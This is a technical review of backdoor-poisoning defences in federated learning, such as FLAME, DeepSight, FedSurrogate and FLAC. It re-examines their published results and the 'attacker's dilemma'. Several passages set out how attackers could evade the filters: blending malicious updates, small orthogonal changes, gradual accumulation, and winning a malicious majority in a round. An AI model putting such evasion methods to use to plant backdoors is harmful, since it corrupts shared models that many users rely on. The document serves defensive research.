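Because a neural network is nonlinear, noise across millions of weights can disrupt a behaviour without reversing the change that created it. A backdoor might be more fragile than the main task. Honest clients also repair damage to the main task in the next round, and they usually have more influence on the model than an attacker trying to repair the backdoor. This would explain why noise helps in practice, but it gives no formula for how much noise is enough.

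There is some evidence that noise helps against backdoors. When Nguyen and colleagues increased the noise factor λ on the image and traffic tasks, the attack success rate fell, and so did main-task accuracy. They also credit noise with stopping the backdoor on CIFAR-10, where the filter had let some malicious updates through. But those updates had also been clipped, and the paper reports no CIFAR-10 run with filtering and clipping but without noise, so clipping may have stopped the backdoor. The same uncertainty applies to an adaptive attack that worked every time against the filter alone and never against the complete defence.

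Du and colleagues tested clipping with and without noise on a single model trained on MNIST. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the backdoor worked on 97.12% of trigger inputs. Clipping each example's gradient, without any noise, reduced this to 0.35%. Adding noise at four different levels gave rates between 0.28% and 0.37%, with no clear trend. Clipping therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. FLAME clips whole client updates instead of single examples, so the result may not carry over, but it shows why a test of clipping and noise together cannot establish that noise was necessary.

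DeepSight clips the remaining updates with the same median rule as FLAME, without adding noise. The attack success rate under DeepSight was 0% on text and network traffic, which shows that a good filter with clipping can be enough on these tasks.

### What FLAME achieved in its own tests

FLAME performed well against several attacks in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, and the problems with the theorem do not invalidate those results. All figures in the table are percentages.

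| Attack and dataset | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: FLAME | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale, Reddit | 100 | 0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Constrain-and-scale, CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 0 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| Constrain-and-scale, network traffic | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Distributed backdoor (split trigger), CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
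| Projected gradient descent, CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 0.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |

The edge-case attack uses rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. Projected gradient descent keeps the malicious model within a set distance of the global model during training.

FLAME lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points under the constrain-and-scale attack, but by 5.0 points in the edge-case test and 3.7 points with projected gradient descent. The last two results contradict Nguyen and colleagues' statement that the loss was below 0.4 points in all experiments. The paper does not report how much of these losses came from the filter, clipping or noise.

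Nguyen and colleagues also tested FLAME against constrain-and-scale attacks with different backdoors: five trigger phrases on Reddit, 13 types of malware traffic across 24 types of device, and all 90 ways of making the CIFAR-10 model mistake one class for another. They report that FLAME stopped the attack in every case.

The FLAME paper also compares FLAME with other defences against the constrain-and-scale attack. Each cell in the next table gives the attack success rate and then main-task accuracy, in percent. "Clipping and noise" again means the conventional defence without a filter. "Median of weights" sets every weight in the global model to the median of the clients' values, whereas FLAME uses a median only to choose the clipping bound.

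| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 22.7 | – / 92.2 | – / 100 |
| Krum | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
| AUROR | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 96.6 |
| AFA | 100 / 22.4 | 0 / 91.7 | 100 / 87.4 |
| Clipping and noise | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| Median of weights | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
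| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

Only FLAME and the median of weights stopped the backdoor on all three datasets, and the median of weights reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 42 percentage points. Conventional clipping and noise reduced accuracy on all three datasets and left a working backdoor on two. FLAME's advantage over conventional clipping and noise is good evidence for combining a filter with an adaptive clipping bound, though it does not show how much FLAME's noise contributed.

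Nguyen and colleagues also built a simpler combination for CIFAR-10 from k-means filtering, a fixed clipping bound of 1.0 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The backdoor still worked on 51.9% of trigger inputs, and accuracy was 60.24%. With FLAME in the same scenario, the backdoor worked on 0% of trigger inputs, and accuracy was 89.87%.

The FLAME paper presents this as evidence for the defence's adaptive design. The two defences differ in all three steps, so the test does not show which of them mattered. Extra noise cannot explain FLAME's success, because the simpler defence added ten times as much noise, relative to the clipping bound, as FLAME does on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor survived.

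## The attacker's dilemma, premise by premise

FLAME and DeepSight combine a filter with clipping because of an argument about the attacker's options. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLGUARD*, the first version of the FLAME paper, believed they were the first to point out that clustering, clipping and noise together stop an attacker from trading strength for stealth. Rieger and colleagues based DeepSight on the same argument and called it the adversarial dilemma. It has four premises:

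1. A strongly trained backdoor makes an update stand out, so the filter removes it.
2. A weakly trained backdoor has little effect, because honest updates dilute it.
3. Scaling up a weak update does not help, because clipping undoes the scaling.
4. No attack in between is both inconspicuous enough to pass the filter and strong enough to survive averaging.

The first three premises can be true while the fourth is false. Suppose backdoor strength ranges from 0 to 10, the filter catches everything above 6, and averaging removes everything below 4. A backdoor of strength 5 then survives both. The dilemma holds only if the filter's limit is below the averaging limit, and neither paper calculates either limit.

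### Strong training does not always look suspicious

In the constrain-and-scale attack, a malicious client trains its model to minimise

L = α · L_train + (1 − α) · L_anomaly

Here L_train measures the model's errors on the client's data, including the poisoned examples, and L_anomaly measures how far the model has moved from the global model. The attacker can strengthen the backdoor by raising α or the poisoned data rate. Nguyen and colleagues argue that either change makes the malicious model less like the honest clients' models.

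Rieger and colleagues make the same argument about labels. They estimate that a backdoor needs a poisoned data rate of at least 20% to survive clipping, and that this much backdoor data concentrates the client's labels on the attacker's target. The estimate comes from tests on a weather station, a smart speaker and a digital photo frame, where clipping alone stopped the backdoor at low poisoned data rates but not at high ones.

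An attacker could try to avoid this concentration by making the backdoor more complex. Rieger and colleagues simulated this on network traffic by training malicious clients to hide up to 13 kinds of Mirai malware traffic at once, with a poisoned data rate of 65%. They ran each attack for ten rounds with no defence, with each layer alone and with the complete defence. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over nine device types.

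| Kinds of malware traffic | No defence | Clipping only | Filter only | DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80.3 | 56.2 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 48.2 | 31.2 | 41.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 41.7 | 13.9 | 30.4 | 0.3 |
| 13 | 43.9 | 11.5 | 42.9 | 1.1 |

The filter stopped the simplest backdoor completely but made almost no difference to the most complex one, even though nearly two thirds of the malicious clients' data was backdoor data in both cases. DeepSight therefore does not detect heavy training on a backdoor unless that training also concentrates on a few labels. Rieger and colleagues say in the main text that filtering fails for complex backdoors, but in an appendix they call it "still effective" with four kinds of traffic, where it only lowered the attack success rate from 41.7% to 30.4%.

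By contrast, clipping did little against the simplest backdoor and much more against complex ones. Rieger and colleagues explain that a complex backdoor needs a long update even before the attacker scales it, so clipping shrinks it more.

More complex backdoors are also harder to plant when there is no defence, as the first column shows. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) had already found this in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, using EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. Without a defence, the success of their attacks depended largely on the fraction of malicious clients and the complexity of the targeted task.

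The last column is the best evidence for the dilemma in either paper, because the two layers together did far better than their separate results suggest. With 13 kinds of traffic, the filter alone lowered the attack success rate by one percentage point. Adding the filter to clipping lowered the rate from 11.5% to 1.1%.

One possible explanation is that, without clipping, a few malicious updates that pass the filter can implant the backdoor if the attacker scales them up. A filter that removes most malicious updates would then look useless by itself but help once clipping limits the updates it misses. The averages could also hide differences between devices, with the filter working on some and clipping on others. Rieger and colleagues do not report results for each device, so the table does not show which explanation is right.

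### Dilution reduces a weak backdoor but may not erase it

The argument for the second premise is that honest updates outnumber malicious ones. If m of the L accepted updates each push the global model a distance b towards the backdoor, the average moves by (m/L) · b. With 25 malicious updates among 100 accepted, it moves by b/4.

That is a fourfold reduction, which may or may not be enough. Honest updates cancel the rest only if they push the other way. Sun and colleagues allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the attacker's target inputs, and training on those examples works directly against the backdoor. If the trigger is a phrase that no honest user types, nobody has examples that contradict it. Honest training can still weaken the backdoor by changing the weights it depends on, but only as a side effect.

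DeepSight's tests with low poisoned data rates come closest to testing this premise. The filter missed all 25 malicious updates at a rate of 5% and six of them at 8% and 10%, yet the attack success rate was always 0%. This could mean that so little poisoned data is harmless. At the 5% rate, it made up about 1.25% of all the training data in a round, if clients held equal amounts.

The MNIST experiment by Du and colleagues is evidence against that conclusion, since poisoning 1% of the images was enough without clipping. The tasks differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Rieger and colleagues themselves attribute the 0% result to clipping, not dilution. Their low-rate tests support a narrower claim than the second premise, namely that weak training fails against averaging and clipping together.

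### Clipping limits scaling without cancelling it

An attacker who controls m of n clients can make up for dilution by multiplying each malicious update b by n/m. With 25 malicious clients among 100, the factor is 4, and the average moves by (25/100) · 4b = b, as far as if every client had sent b.

Clipping stops an attacker from scaling up an update only above the median length. Suppose the clipping bound is 1 and a weakly trained malicious update has a length of 0.5. Multiplying it by 4 gives a length of 2, which the server cuts back to 1, still twice the original length. The third premise is therefore too strong as stated, since an attacker can scale a shorter update up to the bound.

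Clipping also does not stop a strong backdoor that fits within the bound. The simplest malware backdoor kept an attack success rate of 87.5% against clipping alone, probably because its updates were still strong enough after the server shortened them.

### Attacks that passed DeepSight's filter untouched

In three of DeepSight's tests, the filter removed no updates, and the backdoor still failed. Two of the tests used CIFAR-10, and 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. The other used traffic from the Ednet Gateway, a hub that collects readings from household sensors, and 25% of the clients were malicious. All figures in the table are percentages.

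| Test | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: DeepSight | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixed labels | 100 | 0 | 84.1 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10, one label per client | 100 | 0 | 76.6 | 91.9 |
| Ednet Gateway | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

When each client held images of a single class, the filter found no malicious updates. DeepSight looks for clients whose labels are unusually uniform, and here the honest clients' labels were as uniform as possible. The filter also missed every malicious update in the test with mixed labels, and Rieger and colleagues do not explain why. On MNIST, with the same number of clients and the same malicious share, it caught all the malicious updates.

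According to DeepSight, most malicious updates for the Ednet Gateway had slightly more threshold exceedings than the boundary of 29, yet the malicious updates averaged 27.75. Both statements can be true. If three quarters of the malicious updates had 30 exceedings and the rest had 21, the average would be 27.75. The classifier would then flag only a quarter of them, fewer than the third that the vote requires for rejection.

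The two CIFAR-10 attacks worked every time without a defence. With the defence, they passed the filter but still failed, most likely because of clipping. This fits FLAME's comparison, in which conventional clipping and noise also stopped a CIFAR-10 backdoor without a filter.

The Ednet result is harder to interpret. The Ednet Gateway was also one of the nine device types in the complexity test, where clipping alone left an average attack success rate of 87.5% for the simplest backdoor. Either this device was an exception, or the lower poisoned data rate in the later test (50% instead of 65%) explains the difference. Rieger and colleagues partly attribute the result to separating honest and malicious models. This may refer to the last round, in which DeepSight sends each client the average for its own cluster. If so, the 0% figure does not measure the effect of clipping alone.

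The device tests contain another trap. DeepSight's attack success rate was 0% on all 24 device types, but on three of them, a weather station, a smart plug and a speaker, it was also 0% without any defence. Those three results say nothing about whether the defence works. (The weather station in DeepSight's main comparison had an undefended rate of 100%, so the attacks or settings must have differed.)

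Nguyen and colleagues varied how unevenly they distributed the CIFAR-10 classes among clients, from a random mix to one class per client. FLAME's filter also missed the malicious models when the distribution was very uneven, but the attack success rate stayed at 0% across the whole range. They measured this in a round when the model had nearly finished training, so the result doesn't show how the same attack would do over a longer period.

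### Attacks designed to blend in

Both teams also tested attackers who deliberately fill the gap between honest and malicious updates. Nguyen and colleagues call their version model alignment. In their test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a randomly chosen share of its data, between 5% and 20%. The least poisoned updates should resemble honest ones, and the others should form a chain leading away from them, with no clear gap where clustering could separate the two groups.

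| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Removal precision | Accepted-benign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME's filter only | 100 | 91.98 | 0 | 33.04 |
| Complete FLAME | 0 | 100 | 5.68 | 33.33 |

The filter raised the attacker's share of the updates from 40% of those submitted to about 67% of those accepted. Removing updates at random would have left the share at about 40%.

The paper gives no counts, but the percentages nearly determine them. As printed, the first row would require about 39.5 honest updates among those accepted. Swapping the two accepted-benign figures makes both rows match whole numbers exactly:

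- The filter alone removed 80 updates, all of them honest, and accepted 40 honest and 80 malicious ones.
- In the run with complete FLAME, the filter removed 83 honest and five malicious updates, and accepted 37 honest and 75 malicious ones.

FLAME's clustering method probably explains the outcome. The filter links the closest updates first, and the group it accepts must contain a majority, at least 101 of 200. If the 80 malicious updates were closer to one another than the honest ones were, they could all have linked up early. The group would then have needed only 21 honest members, and the filter rejected most of the other honest clients as outliers.

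These numbers matter for the second premise because malicious updates outnumbered honest ones by two to one after filtering. Honest updates therefore could not have diluted them in the way the argument describes. The malicious updates were also strong enough to matter, since the backdoor worked every time when the server used only the filter. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless say FLAME succeeds because aligning malicious updates with honest ones weakens the attack, and noise then averages it out. Clipping is at least as plausible an explanation, but they did not test the filter with only clipping or only noise added.

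The test also shows why it matters which updates determine the clipping bound. The text of *FLGUARD* describes using the median length of the accepted updates, while its algorithm listing uses the median of all updates, as FLAME does. In this test, the attacker would have controlled the median of the accepted updates, most of which were malicious, but not the median of all 200, because 120 came from honest clients.

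DeepSight did much better in its own version of this test, which used the same numbers of clients and the same range of poisoned data rates. Its filter passed all the honest updates and only 19 malicious ones, reducing the malicious share from 40% to about 14%. Rieger and colleagues also tried a simple filter that used only cosine distances and k-means, and it removed no malicious updates. The complete FLAME and DeepSight defences both stopped the backdoor, but DeepSight relied much less on clipping.

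Most of the papers' other adaptive attacks failed because the attacker had to damage the backdoor to hide it, as the dilemma predicts. For example, Rieger and colleagues added random noise to malicious models at 36 levels. The attack never succeeded, and at the highest levels the noise had ruined the backdoor in the malicious models themselves. An attack that trained the model without changing its output layer failed in the same way.

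### A claimed bypass of FLAME

Under the attacker's dilemma, some malicious updates are expected to pass the filter, so getting past it is not enough to defeat the defence. An early dispute about FLAME concerned this point. *More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied backdoors in federated graph neural networks, which learn from structures such as molecules, including attacks that split the trigger among several malicious clients.

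According to Nguyen and colleagues, Xu's team had claimed that these attacks could bypass FLAME. When the two teams discussed the claim, they found that Xu's team had implemented FLAME's clustering without its clipping or noise. Xu's team corrected the paper, which now lists FoolsGold as the only defence they tested.

The objection is fair, and FLAME's own alignment test supports it, because the attack in that test also got past the filter but the complete defence stopped it. But this does not show that FLAME would have stopped the attacks on graph networks, and Nguyen and colleagues report no test of the complete defence against them.

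### Why the middle ground remains an empirical question

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, put the question behind the fourth premise into a more formal framework. They describe an attack by its deviation δ, the distance between the average update expected from honest clients and the average expected from malicious ones:

δ = ‖E[average honest update] − E[average malicious update]‖

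Filters and limits on influence work best when δ is large. Removal methods, which train the averaged model further on clean data, work best when δ is small, because a weak backdoor takes less retraining to erase. If filters and limits stop every attack above δ₁ and removal stops every attack below δ₂, an attacker can succeed only between δ₂ and δ₁. That range is empty if δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences achieves this.

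In their view, FLAME does not contain such a pair, because its clustering and clipping both handle large differences, the first in direction and the second in length. They regard its noise as protection against attacks by a small number of clients. That leaves small deviations submitted by many clients, and the fourth premise needs the most support in that case.

A single distance is a crude measure of an attack because two updates can deviate equally far but carry very different backdoors. For instance, δ can rise without strengthening the backdoor if every malicious update contains the same extra change to weights that the backdoor does not depend on. The framework still shows that a proof of the dilemma would need a value for each limit and a reason why the limits overlap for every attack.

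FLAME and DeepSight offer experiments instead. Rieger and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 1, learning rates from 0.1 down to 0.0000001 and between one and 100 passes over the data, and they report an attack success rate of 0% in every case. The search was broad, but it covered only variations of known attacks, and they seem to have changed most settings one at a time. An untested combination of settings, or a kind of attack that did not exist yet, could still get past the defense.

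A backdoor may also need only a small change to the model. If an attacker takes an honest update and adds a change a tenth as long at right angles to it, the result differs from the original by a cosine distance of only about 0.005 and is 0.5% longer. Differences this small are unlikely to trigger a direction-based filter or a clipping bound. Whether such a change can hold a working backdoor depends on the network and the task, but the dilemma assumes that it cannot.

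Small changes may add up as well. If honest updates have a length of 1 and 20% of the accepted updates contain an extra change of length 0.1, the average moves by 0.02 towards the backdoor in one round. Suppose that honest training then erases a fraction q of the accumulated shift x in every round:

x_next = (1 − q) · x + 0.02

The shift levels off at 0.02/q, where q is the fraction of it that honest training erases each round. That limit is 0.2 if q is 10%, but if q is 1% it is 2, a hundred times the push from a single round. The same updates could therefore be harmless in one system and effective in another, and neither paper measures q. Rieger and colleagues do assume that q is above zero, since they usually start attacks late in training so that later rounds do not undo the backdoor.

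Most of DeepSight's tests were too short to reveal slow accumulation. Many ran for 10 or 20 rounds, while the text model had trained for 5,000 rounds before the attack began. In the longest attack, malicious clients spent 150 rounds trying to plant an edge-case backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. The attack success rate was 53.06% without a defence and 7.14% with DeepSight, below the 11.2% the model produced by mistake with no attack. This result is encouraging, but the attack was not designed to stay small and build up gradually.

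Neither defence would detect such a pattern from earlier rounds. Nguyen and colleagues describe FLAME as independent of those rounds, meaning that it does not record which clients it excluded. This lets clients join and leave freely, but it also lets a client send a slightly suspicious update in every round without the suspicion growing. DeepSight's filter likewise uses only the current updates and global model.

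Fenaux and colleagues have since reported that an attacker can get a working backdoor past FLAME if it sees every honest update before submitting its own. DeepSight's threat model rules out such an attacker. When they added further training on clean data after FLAME's averaging, the combined defence withstood all their attacks. The extra step requires a small clean dataset on the server, which FLAME and DeepSight were designed to do without.

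## Two assumptions about honest clients: majority and similarity

The server in FLAME and DeepSight has no examples of honest updates, so it can only infer what is normal from the updates it receives. Both defences therefore need most clients in a round to be honest. FLAME also needs the honest updates to be similar enough to form one cluster, and DeepSight needs most honest clients to have training data with reasonably varied labels.

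### What happens at half and above

Nguyen and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60% on image, text and network traffic data. Below half, FLAME accepted only honest updates and the backdoor failed. At exactly half, it accepted every update. Above half, it accepted most of the malicious ones.

With 60 malicious and 40 honest clients, any group of 51 contains at least 11 malicious updates. If the malicious updates are the more similar ones, they are grouped first and can fill the group. The filter would then raise the malicious share from 60% of the submitted updates to 100% of the accepted ones. On the image data, FLAME still rejected some malicious updates when more than half of the clients were malicious. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these malicious clients held different kinds of images, so their updates were not all alike.

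Clipping also fails when most clients are malicious. The clipping bound is the median length of all updates, so an attacker who controls 60 of 100 clients can move the bound outside the range of honest lengths.

DeepSight would fail differently, because its classifier compares each update's number of threshold exceedings with half the median. Suppose honest updates have 57 exceedings and malicious ones have 20. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, the median is 57 and the boundary is 28.5, so the classifier flags every malicious update. With 60 malicious clients, the median is 20 and the boundary is 10, so it flags no updates and the server accepts all 100.

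In *FedAMM*, Gai, Wang and colleagues tested FLAME and several other defences on MNIST. Once more than half the clients were malicious, the attack success rate rose above 99% for every existing defence except FLTrust, which has clean data on the server.

### The majority has to hold in every round

Large federated systems usually train on a random sample of clients in each round, so the malicious share varies from round to round. Suppose 25% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random. The number of malicious clients, X, then follows a binomial distribution:

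P(X = k) = C(10, k) · 0.25ᵏ · 0.75¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of ten. Adding the terms from k = 6 to 10 gives a 2.0% chance of a malicious majority. Including k = 5 gives a 7.8% chance of at least a tie. FLAME's rule fails even in a tie, because the accepted group needs six members and only five clients are honest.

A 2% chance per round accumulates over many rounds of training. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one malicious majority is about 86%. The next table gives the single-round chances at other sample sizes, and for a population that is 40% malicious.

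| Clients per round | Majority, 25% malicious | At least a tie, 25% malicious | Majority, 40% malicious | At least a tie, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 7.8% | 16.6% | 36.7% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 12.8% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 0.004% | 0.012% | 5.7% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 0.000002% | 0.000007% | 1.7% | 2.7% |

Larger rounds help because the malicious share of the sampled clients varies less. If the malicious share of the population is q, the share in a sample of n clients has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). For q = 0.25, this is 13.7 percentage points with ten clients and 4.3 points with 100, so a share of one half is 1.8 standard deviations above the average with ten clients and 5.8 with 100. At q = 0.4, the average is only ten points below one half, so even with 100 clients, about one round in 60 has a malicious majority.

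FLAME's test with changing participation could not have produced a malicious majority in any round. Nguyen and colleagues drew between 60 and 90 clients per round from a population of 100 that included 25 malicious clients. The attack failed in every round, but even if all 25 malicious clients had been in a round of 60, they would have made up only 41.7% of it.

### Why one bad round can outlast the others

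Suppose six of the ten clients in a round are malicious and their updates are very similar. FLAME accepts the first group of at least six similar updates it finds, which here is the malicious group, and rejects all four honest clients. Apart from the added noise, the new global model then comes entirely from the attacker's updates. The attacker also controls the median update length, so clipping may not limit the damage.

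The server gets no clear warning when malicious clients are the majority in a round. With ten clients split six to four, FLAME accepts six updates and rejects four whether the six are honest or malicious. If the next round has an honest majority again, the filter works as intended, but it only decides which new updates to add to the global model and does not look for a backdoor already in it.

Honest training may gradually erase the backdoor, but malicious clients in later rounds only have to maintain it. Their updates therefore also carry a weaker form of the label signal that DeepSight uses.

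FLAME keeps no records of which clients it accepted in earlier rounds. Such records would at least let the server detect that it had rejected clients it usually accepts, though they help less in a system with millions of phones, where the same client may not return for a long time.

### An honest majority also has to hold together

FLAME can fail well before half of the clients are malicious. Its filter accepts the first linked group that contains more than half of the updates, so enough honest updates have to link up before a malicious one joins them. With 100 clients, that means 51 honest updates. If ten clients are malicious, 39 of the 90 honest updates can be left out of the group, but if 45 are malicious, only four of the 55 can be.

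We can picture each update as a dot on a sheet of paper, with similar updates close together. Twelve honest dots are spread over the page, each about three centimetres from its nearest neighbours. Eight malicious dots sit in a patch the size of a coin, because the malicious clients all train on the same backdoor. The accepted group must contain a majority of the 20 dots, so it needs at least 11.

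In an example with 12 honest and eight malicious clients, each client's update is a dot, and the malicious dots are close enough together to fit under a coin. If they lie ten centimetres from the nearest honest dot, the honest dots link up with each other at a distance of three centimetres and form the majority, so the server rejects the malicious updates. If the malicious dots lie three centimetres from their honest neighbours, they form a group before any honest dots link up, and adding three honest dots is enough to make that group the majority. The server then rejects the other nine honest clients, and the malicious share rises from 40% of all updates to 73% of those accepted.

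The two cases have the same number of malicious clients, and the malicious updates are equally tightly clustered in both. The outcome depends on whether the gap between the honest updates and the malicious cluster is wider than the gaps among the honest updates. Heterogeneous data widens the gaps among the honest updates, so it can turn the first case into the second.

Gai and colleagues took the models from a test with 60% malicious clients, reduced them to two dimensions and plotted them. The malicious models lay closer together, while some honest ones lay far from the centre. Gai and colleagues suggest that differences in the clients' data caused this. When HDBSCAN could form any number of clusters, it found seven and split the honest models among several of them.

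*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of defence can fail even when most clients are honest. Its method starts with a similar majority rule and then corrects the rule's mistakes. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the attack success rate stayed below 1.6% up to a malicious share of 35%, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. At 45%, there are 11 honest clients and the rule needs a group of 11, so every honest update has to join the group before any malicious one does.

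### What heterogeneous data did to FLAME and DeepSight

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of heterogeneity on CIFAR-10 by dividing the clients into ten groups, one for each class. Each client received a fixed fraction of its images from its group's class and the rest at random. At 0%, all clients had similar data, while at 100%, a client in the "cat" group had only cat images.

FLAME accepted only honest updates at low fractions, but its filter missed the malicious models at very high fractions, though the attack still failed. Main-task accuracy fell from 91.9% at a fraction of 60% to 91.0% at 100%. FLAME also stopped an edge-case attack at every level of heterogeneity tested.

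Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise with stopping the constrain-and-scale attack at the highest fractions, though the test does not separate the noise's effect from that of clipping. They say the filter's mistakes reduced accuracy so little because the model had almost finished training. Early in training, the model has more to learn from the clients that the filter rejects.

DeepSight does not assume that honest updates resemble one another, but it does assume that most honest clients train on varied labels. In a similar test, where every client held images of only one class, its filter removed nothing. The threshold for counting exceedings is a fraction of the update's largest NEUP, so every update has at least one exceeding. If most honest clients train on one class and have one exceeding each, the median is 1 and the classifier's boundary is 0.5. No update can fall below that, however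 uniform its labels.

Under the rule in DeepSight's text, the classifier can flag a client only if the median is above 2. This makes it a poor fit for systems in which each client naturally has only one kind of data, such as a sensor that records a single type of event. Clipping is then the main protection, since DeepSight adds no noise.

### Who pays for false positives

Rieger and colleagues criticise majority filters for treating every unusual update as suspicious. Such a filter cannot distinguish an update that is unusual because of a backdoor from one that is unusual because the client's data differ from everyone else's. When it rejects honest updates (false positives), the resulting model performs poorly on the data of the rejected clients.

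Rejecting honest clients at random would do much less harm than rejecting those with unusual data. If a filter dropped a random third of honest clients in each round, every client would still contribute in most of the rounds it joined. But a client with rare data is likely to be unusual in every round, so a filter based on similarity may reject it repeatedly, and the model would then never learn from data that only that client has.

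Little of this loss shows up in average accuracy. Suppose 5% of a phone keyboard's users write in a dialect, and a filter always rejects their updates. If accuracy for them drops from 22% to 10%, average accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points. The published tests of FLAME and DeepSight include overall accuracy and the number of rejected updates, but not how well the final model works for the clients whose updates the filter rejected.

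When Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight without an attack, it soon caught up with an undefended model, but that comparison also measured only average accuracy. They add that FLGuard, the early version of FLAME, loses accuracy because it excludes many honest clients, especially if the server uses it from the start.

### FedSurrogate gives rejected clients a second check

Abacha and colleagues designed FedSurrogate to reduce false positives. For each layer of the network, the server averages the cosine distances between all pairs of updates. It keeps the five layers with the highest averages relative to the median layer, which are the layers where the clients disagree most. It then runs HDBSCAN on those layers alone and trusts the majority cluster. When a backdoor changes only a small part of a large network, this keeps the other layers from diluting the difference.

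The server then scores every client on how well its weights in a fixed set of later layers align with the average update. It averages each client's scores over the rounds, so an honest client that looks odd in one round can recover. Trusted clients with outlying scores become suspects, and suspects with good scores become trusted again at a reduced weight of 0.7.

The paper is inconsistent about whether high or low scores indicate an honest client. It states that honest clients have high scores, but its rules demote trusted clients with unusually high scores and clear suspects with low ones. Anyone implementing the method has to work out which is intended.

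In the updates that remain suspect, FedSurrogate replaces the five critical layers with those of the most similar trusted client and keeps the other layers. It gives the resulting update a weight of 0.3. If 16 trusted clients have full weight and four malicious ones are treated this way, the malicious clients still contribute 1.2/17.2, or about 7%, of the average in the other layers. The method therefore assumes that the backdoor is in the layers it replaces.

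Abacha and colleagues divided four image datasets unevenly among clients. Their main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, with 30% of each malicious client's data poisoned. FedSurrogate rejected 1.1% to 9.1% of honest updates, while FLAME rejected 31.4% to 32.0%. FedSurrogate also kept the attack success rate below 2.1%.

The share of honest updates that FLAME rejected hardly varied between datasets because its majority rule largely determines that share. With 20 clients, FLAME must accept at least 11 updates. If it accepts only 11 and rejects all four malicious updates, it also rejects five of the 16 honest ones, or 31.25%. If it rejected every update in just one of the 100 rounds, the average would rise to 31.9%, the figure that appears most often in the results.

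FedSurrogate also had higher accuracy than FLAME. The next table gives main-task accuracy in percent, averaged over three attacks.

| Dataset and division among clients | No defence | FLAME | FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 92.16 | 88.59 | 91.22 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 90.05 | 83.30 | 87.65 |
| CIFAR-100, even | 71.11 | 59.60 | 69.15 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | 69.75 | 56.75 | 66.68 |

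Abacha and colleagues attribute FLAME's losses to its rejection of honest clients, but their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. On CIFAR-100, FLAME lost 13.0 percentage points when the data were uneven, and it still lost 11.5 points when the data were evenly divided and the rejected clients had nothing unusual to contribute. FLAME's noise and clipping may account for much of the loss, but the study did not test them separately.

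FedSurrogate's low false-positive rate also depends on a threshold for rescuing suspected clients. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 24.7% with the threshold at 0.1 and 3.7% at 0.4, the value FedSurrogate uses. Choosing that value relied on knowing which clients were malicious, which a real server would not know. When an attack poisoned only the layers that mattered most to the backdoor, the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 16.4%, although the attack succeeded on only 1.1% of trigger inputs.

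The record of past scores improves on a filter without memory, but it only works if clients take part in more than one round. All 20 clients took part in every round of the main tests.

### FLAC treats the tightest group as suspicious

In *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues assume, contrary to FLAME, that malicious clients, because they share a goal, resemble one another more than honest clients do. Their defence, FLAC, therefore treats the tighter of two groups as malicious.

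FLAC measures two cosine distances between clients and adds them with adjustable weights. One compares the clients' models, with extra weight on the output layer, and the other compares how each client's model has changed over the last three rounds. The server links all clients in a minimum spanning tree and cuts the longest link, which leaves two groups. In the earlier example, with updates at 0, 2, 5, 9, 14, 30 and 31 degrees, the cut falls between 14 and 30. FLAC would flag the malicious pair because it is the tighter group, and would keep all five honest updates, including the one at 14 degrees that FLAME rejects.

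The server also runs DBSCAN and flags the cluster whose members vary most. If all clients fall into a single cluster, it treats the round as free of attack. If more than half of the clients are flagged, it ignores the clustering, on the assumption that an attacker would not control so many. It then clips the remaining models.

FLAC replaces the assumption that honest updates are alike with the assumption that malicious ones are. Honest clients with nearly identical data could form the tightest group in the round, and FLAC would then flag them. This could easily happen with smart-home devices of the same model. If an attacker's clients pursue different backdoors, their updates might not form a tight group.

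Yuan and colleagues tested FLAC on eight time-series datasets and three image datasets, with data divided unevenly among the clients. On CIFAR-10 with mislabelled training data, accuracy was 88.4% with FLAC, 44.2% without a defence and 89.2% without an attack. On the time-series data, FLAC rejected more than 90% of the attackers. On one of these datasets, the spanning tree found 170 attackers over the whole run and DBSCAN found 165, but only 122 were found by both.

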